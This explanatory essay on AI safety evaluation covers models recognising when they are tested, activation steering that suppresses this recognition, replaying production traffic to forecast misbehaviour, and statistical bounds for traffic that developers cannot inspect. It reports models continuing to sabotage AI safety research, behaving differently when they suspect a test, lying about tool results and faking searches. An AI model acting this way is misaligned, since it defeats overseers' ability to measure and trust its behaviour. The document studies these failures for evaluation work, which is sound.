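Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise and see whether behaviour changes. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured recognition with probes, with a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. It compared several kinds of test with its own staff's real coding sessions. Tests derived from such sessions produced the least recognition. They scored about the same as real sessions on the probes, but markedly higher on the other two measures. Whether the tests were realistic enough therefore depends on which measure is right.

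All the measures rose when the scenario itself was suspicious, for example when the model found a note explaining how to undermine the security of its own test environment. Anthropic points out that a real event of this kind might also look like a test. If so, the model would be equally suspicious in deployment, and recognising the test would cause no error. Anthropic cannot check this because it has no reliable source of real conversations with such high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) similarly finds that recognition in open-weight models depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the surrounding scenario looks.

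The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 5 using new methods for making tests realistic, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces the findings. In one set of tests, AISI gave Opus 5 ordinary AI safety research to do, and the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of cases. In the other set, the model had to continue a record in which it had already begun to sabotage the research. It mentioned testing in 2.8% of these cases and actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482.

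AISI also showed models a real record next to a synthetic copy and asked which was real. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at telling real records from copies | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 was the best at spotting copies and continued the sabotage least often, as one would expect if recognition made it behave well. But Mythos 5 was the second best and continued the sabotage most often, so the five models show no clear pattern. The models differ in many other ways, and AISI measured their accuracy at spotting copies on records from the first set of tests but measured the sabotage in the second set.

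If Opus 5 always said so when it recognised a test, its rate of continuing the sabotage when it did not recognise one could be at most about 2.9%. AISI does not assume this. It says it cannot be confident that good results represent behaviour in deployment, because there is some evidence that models can act on recognising a test without mentioning it.

According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, the model said more often that it recognised a test, and Anthropic responded partly by using test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. AISI's 86% comes from different tests, but it is a reason for developers to measure whether a model can tell the difference instead of relying on their own judgement.

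### Suppressing recognition inside a model

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the test. In *activation steering*, they find a pattern of activity associated with an idea, such as being in a test, and add or subtract it. If subtracting the pattern for being in a test raises the failure rate, the model may have been failing less often because it recognised the test.

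Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried steering on a model they had trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model behave in tests as it would in deployment, even though they had derived the steering pattern from the model before this training. This shows that steering can remove such a difference, but the behaviour was harmless and had been trained in deliberately. Steering may work less well on a difference that arises during ordinary training.

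Suppressing test recognition has had varied effects on Anthropic's models. In 2025, it sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some misbehaviour by that model, mainly cooperation with misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar rise in cooperation with misuse and little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. AllThings.How, a technology website, reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in a later Claude model than in earlier ones, but gives no figures. Anthropic describes the changes in Mythos 5's behaviour as generally limited.

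A rise in cooperation with misuse under steering has two possible explanations, both of which Anthropic offers for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than it appears to be in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it notices a suspicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real misuse request. If the second explanation is right, steering disables a working safeguard and the steered failure rate is higher than r_D.

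Steering may also fail to remove all recognition of a test. Mowshowitz notes that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention testing less, but had much less effect on recognition that it did not mention.

### From a measured difference to a sensitivity parameter

The company needs an upper limit on how far r_D exceeds the tested rate of 2%. Suppose its assistant shows signs of recognising that it is being tested in 40% of tests. When the company makes the same tests more realistic, recognition falls to 10% and the failure rate rises to 2.6%. This increase of 0.6 percentage points is a lower limit on the difference between the failure rates in testing and in use, provided that the changes did not make the tests harder in some other way and that removing the remaining recognition would not bring the failure rate back down.

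The second assumption may not hold, because a model might behave worse in a test if it concludes that no real person can be harmed. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that recognition and misbehaviour generally rose together across six steering conditions in the Mythos Preview experiments. If recognising a test simply made the model behave better, we would expect misbehaviour to fall as recognition rose.

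An estimate for tests with no recognition at all requires more. Let f_A be the failure rate when the assistant recognises a test and f_N the rate when it does not, and assume that both stay the same when the tests become more realistic. Then

0.4·f_A + 0.6·f_N = 2.0%

0.1·f_A + 0.9·f_N = 2.6%

The solution is f_A = 0.8% and f_N = 2.8%. If recognition is the only reason that tests and use differ, r_D is 2.8%.

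This figure depends on how well the company measures recognition. If it missed the same proportion of cases in both sets of tests, f_N would not change. But suppose the more realistic tests mostly stopped the assistant from showing recognition, and the true recognition rates were 60% and 45%. The same failure rates would then give an f_N of 4.4%. The last column below shows the failure rate in the untested 30% at which the company would reach its 5% limit, as a multiple of r_D.

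| Basis for r_D | r_D | Overall rate if untested requests fail equally often | Tipping point for the untested group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.0 |
| More realistic tests | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.1 |
| No recognition, from measured shares of 40% and 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| No recognition, from true shares of 60% and 45% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 1.5 |

The assumption that only recognition matters is also doubtful. Anthropic edited some of Mythos 5's training tasks to look more like real use, and the model then showed fewer of the habits that its automated graders rewarded, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The model recognised a grader only modestly less often, so other features of the tasks must also have influenced those habits, and an estimate based on recognition alone would miss their effects.

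To get an upper limit from steering, evaluators must assume that steering removed all the recognition that affects behaviour. For a lower limit, they must assume that steering did not itself cause failures, for instance by damaging the model or disabling a safeguard. They can partly check for damage by steering with an irrelevant pattern. In its experiments on grader awareness, Anthropic derived one from two sentences about a train. If the irrelevant pattern raises the failure rate just as much, the increase is not evidence about recognition.

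Failure rates from earlier deployments could also support an upper limit. Anthropic argues that its previous models behaved in use broadly as it expected from its tests, and that a dramatic change between models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is unlikely, though possible. The company could make the same argument if it had measured r_D for an earlier version of its assistant, but it would have to assume that the new version resembles the old one. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage eight times as often as Mythos Preview (13.6% of cases against 1.7%), although Anthropic considers the two models similar.

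## Tests on production traffic and the customers they leave out

A test built from real conversations is harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented one, and it contains what users actually ask. But developers can build such tests only from conversations they are allowed to keep and read, and their terms with some customers don't allow this.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

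OpenAI builds some of its benchmarks from production conversations that its earlier models handled badly. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI now also replays a random sample of conversations to estimate ordinary failure rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, which uses a refined version of the list of misaligned behaviours from OpenAI's December 2025 post on production evaluations.

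1. The researchers sample user messages at random from a deployed model's conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Another model checks every reply for each listed misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast for the new model.
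5. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20.

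| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lies about tools. It also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But the real rate was 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases.

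The replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well overall as the assumption that they would match GPT-5.2's. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which kinds those will be. The replay was more convincing at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, it got 12 of 13 such changes right over three releases, compared with 7 for the benchmark of hard cases.

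Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay, for example from tools that worked differently. These replay differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the change in what users asked between the two models would have caused an error of a factor of at most about 2.5.

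OpenAI says a replay of this size can't measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The replay also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it will miss an attack spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of such an attack, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

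### Which conversations were eligible

The replay used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and everything sent through the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also left out conversations with attached files, because their software could not process them. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary gives the share of all use that remained.

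The check after release used the same slice of traffic, so it would not detect a forecast that was accurate for these chats but badly wrong for an API customer's agents.

The researchers tested agents separately, on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another model imitated the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. With these, it imitated the tools well enough that a model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Replaying agent work therefore looks feasible, but OpenAI's staff may use agents differently from its customers.

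There is some evidence on how well results carry over between groups of users. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with ChatGPT's recent rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Both sources are chats with a general assistant, so a company could not use these factors to bound how much worse an agent with access to a bank's databases might be.

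### Traffic that developers cannot read

Under *zero data retention*, a developer deletes a customer's requests and the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers and says OpenAI staff cannot review their content, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps customers' content out of the logs used to look for abuse. Automated systems still check each request as it arrives.

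In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can now store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts the company if it finds any, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations.

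Cloud companies also run copies of Claude for their own customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that for Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider operates the new safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no records from the copies other people run.

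None of these documents gives the share of traffic that the developer's staff cannot read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. This suggests the share is not trivial, but a count of companies can't be converted into a share of requests. Developers and cloud providers bill for use, so they could count these requests without reading them.

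The share matters a great deal to anyone outside the company. In the running example, the invented company's assistant fails on 2% of tested requests and the limit is 5% overall. The overall rate reaches the limit when the untested group's failure rate is

r_U = 2% + 3%/u

| Untested share (u) | Failure rate in the untested group at the limit | As a multiple of the tested rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 31 |
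| 10% | 32% | 16 |
| 20% | 17% | 8.5 |
| 30% | 12% | 6 |
| 50% | 8% | 4 |
| 70% | 6.3% | 3.1 |

If the company publishes only its 2% figure and an outsider knows only that u is between 10% and 50%, the outsider cannot tell whether it would take a fourfold or a sixteenfold difference to break the limit.

### Why contracts may exclude safer or riskier requests

Customers who refuse inspection often have good reasons. Anthropic's customers mentioned rules about who may see privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, and many already monitor their own staff for misuse. Requests from a bank's compliance department probably include fewer attempts to obtain dangerous information than requests from the general public. OpenAI also applies extra safeguards to these customers. According to its documentation, an organisation with zero data retention may get an error message instead of an answer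 if a classifier flags a request as suspicious.

The same terms could also attract or hide riskier use. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to prefer an account whose conversations the developer's staff cannot read. Businesses also give agents access to internal databases and leave them to work on long tasks, so failures without a malicious user may be more likely in these deployments than in a chat.

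Excluded customers can therefore cause more of one harm than everyone else and less of another. For example, they might produce less hate speech but more unauthorised access to computer systems. A company that assumes a single multiple for all harms could then overestimate the hate speech and underestimate the unauthorised access.

### When only some exclusions are related to failure

Some requests are missing from a test for reasons unrelated to how the model would have performed on them. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for this situation. In its example, a trial of antipsychotic drugs measures patients' risk of diabetes. Some patients move house and lose touch with the trial, while others leave because of side effects that may also raise their risk of diabetes. The researchers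 can see which patients are missing but not why.

They assume that patients who are missing for unrelated reasons have the same average outcome as observed patients with the same treatment and recorded features. The bias then comes entirely from the others. Applied to a single failure rate without recorded features, their result becomes

R = r_T + q·(r_I − r_T)

where q is the share of all traffic excluded for reasons related to failure and r_I is the failure rate in that share. The company needs a value or an upper limit for q, but it does not need to know which requests belong to it.

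This is the original formula with q in place of u. If half of the company's untested 30% is missing for unrelated reasons, q is 15% and the bounds run from 1.7% to 16.7%. The overall rate then reaches 5% only if the related half fails 22% of the time. If q is at most about 3.1%, roughly a tenth of the exclusions, the company stays within its limit even if every request in that share fails. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest looking for such tipping points when nobody can justify a particular value.

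It is hard to decide which reasons count as unrelated. A logging fault that deletes records at random times qualifies. OpenAI's exclusion of conversations with attachments may not, even though it results from a technical limitation. An attached file can contain hidden instructions that make an agent act against its user, so requests with files may fail in ways that other requests cannot. A contract that forbids inspection is harder still to call unrelated, because it separates customers by industry and by what they use the model for. If the company cannot defend a low value of q, it has to use the bounds for the whole untested group.

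### Following up a random sample

Survey researchers have an older solution that needs no assumption about why people are missing. An agency sends a cheap questionnaire by post, draws a random sample of the people who do not reply, and makes an expensive effort to interview everyone in that sample in person. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, trace this method to a design that Neyman published in 1938 and Hansen and Hurwitz applied to survey non-response in 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz calculated how many people to contact in each round for a given budget.

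Because the second sample is random, it represents everyone who did not reply, however different they are from those who did. Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that every follow-up interview would succeed, which rarely happens. Coppock and colleagues drop this assumption and use worst-case bounds for the people who are still missing after the second round. Let v be the share of the follow-up sample that remains unobserved and r_F the failure rate among the rest. Then

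(1−u)·r_T + u·(1−v)·r_F ≤ R ≤ (1−u)·r_T + u·(1−v)·r_F + u·v

The width falls from u to u·v.

Suppose the invented company draws 600 requests at random from its untested 30% of traffic and asks the customers concerned for permission to review them. Customers agree for 400 of the 600, and reviewers find 24 failures, or 6%. The follow-up thus covers 20 of the 30 untested percentage points, and the other 10 remain unknown. The lower bound is

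1.4% + 0.2·6% = 2.6%

and the upper bound is 10 points higher, at 12.6%. The company exceeds its 5% limit only if the remaining tenth of traffic fails more than 24% of the time, which is four times the rate in the follow-up. With 700 original tests and 600 follow-up requests, a 95% interval that allows for sampling error runs from about 1.9% to 13.7%.

The follow-up could also have settled the matter against the company. If more than 18% of the reviewed requests had failed, the lower bound would have been above 5%, regardless of how many of the others failed.

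Coppock and colleagues need one assumption, *outcome stability*, which means that each person's result is the same whether the researchers obtain it in the first round or the second. People may answer an interviewer at the door differently from a postal form, and payments offered in the second round may influence what they report. For the company, the assumption fails if a customer's staff avoid risky requests once they know that someone will review them. The company can avoid this by reviewing requests made before anyone asked for permission. The assumption also fails if customers use more lenient reviewers of their own.

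This kind of follow-up needs a record to review. Under pure zero data retention no record exists, so the company would have to arrange for a sample of future requests. Follow-up is easier if customers store their own logs, because a customer could draw a random sample, run the developer's grading software on it and return only the number of failures. The customer could also replay the sampled requests with a new model and report the failures in the same way. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement mentions estimating failure rates like this. Their systems send alerts about suspected misuse, and getting a failure rate from a count of alerts would require measuring how many failures the software misses and how many alerts are false.

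### Whether the evidence settles the decision

After the follow-up, the company still has the same evidence whether the last tenth of its traffic fails 10% of the time or 40%, but it should approve the assistant only if the rate is 10%. Mansouri and Arai (2026) generalize this into a check in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. They group together candidates that have identical test evidence. If the same action is right for every candidate in a group, the evidence is enough to make the decision for that group. Otherwise the group is mixed, and no new score, confidence interval or calibration method calculated from the same evidence can distinguish the candidates. The evaluator has to measure something else or justify an extra assumption.

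Their data come from chemistry and materials science, not from tests of language models. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity results, they used seven laboratory tests of each compound as the evidence, and the decision depended on an eighth, SR-p53. In this dataset, 97.9% of the groups were mixed. In JARVIS, a materials database, the evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity. At the level of detail used in the main analysis, the typical model's predictions did not settle the decision for any of the materials.

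Mansouri and Arai then compared two policies on compounds and materials they had held back. One decided every case by following the majority of similar cases. The other decided only when the evidence from earlier cases was nearly unanimous, and otherwise measured the missing property directly.

| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, following the majority | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions, measuring when unsure | 0.027% | 0.128% |
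| Cases decided without a new measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Highest worthwhile cost of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a wrong decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The fall in wrong decisions is less impressive than it looks, because the second policy measured the answer directly in more than 97% of cases. The last row is more useful because it shows when a measurement is worthwhile, which is when it costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision in JARVIS, or about one eighty-fifth as much in Tox21.

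They also asked which single measurement an evaluator should add next. In JARVIS, their method chose a more accurate calculation of the band gap, which settled 72.0% of the held-back cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54%. Choosing the measurement most like the existing benchmark, or the one with the most uncertain result, settled 15.1%, with wrong decisions in 3.69%. This was an easy comparison because the rival measurement was artificial and resembled formation energy. In Tox21, where no candidate was as close to the property of interest, the best additional test settled only 5.64% of cases.

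The company would make the equivalent mistake if it ran more tests on the 70% of traffic it already tests, because the interval would stay 10 points wide. Reviewing the remaining tenth could change the decision.

### Choices when the bounds straddle the limit

With bounds of 2.6% and 12.6%, the company can restrict the assistant's use, measure more, or accept an assumption and say so.

If the developer stops serving the unobserved tenth of its traffic, the failure rate on the rest is 2.6/90, or 2.9%. It could keep serving about 2 percentage points of the original traffic from that tenth and stay within 5% even if every one of those requests failed. It could also make inspection a condition of use, as Anthropic did with its 30-day rule. Axios reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to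 use the models under that rule. Turning customers away can also move the risk elsewhere, because they may use another developer's model with weaker safeguards.

To measure more, the company would have to persuade customers who refused the first review to take part, perhaps by letting their own staff do the grading. If their requests also fail 6% of the time, the company has to reduce the unobserved part from 10 percentage points to about 1.9 to bring the upper bound below 5%. That requires reviews covering about 94% of the originally untested traffic, so further measurement may narrow the dispute without ending it. Future privacy technology could make this harder. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI itself, even during processing.

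The company's remaining option is to approve the assistant on the stated assumption that the last tenth of traffic fails no more than 24% of the time. The follow-up gives some support for this assumption. Requests in the reviewed part failed three times as often as those in the original tests. If the failure rate tripled again among customers who refuse review, it would be 18% in the last tenth and 4.4% overall. But these customers may differ from those who agree in ways that can't be predicted from earlier ratios. The company should therefore state the assumption beside its figure, say who accepted it, and list the findings that would make it withdraw approval, such as a confirmed rise in alerts from that traffic.
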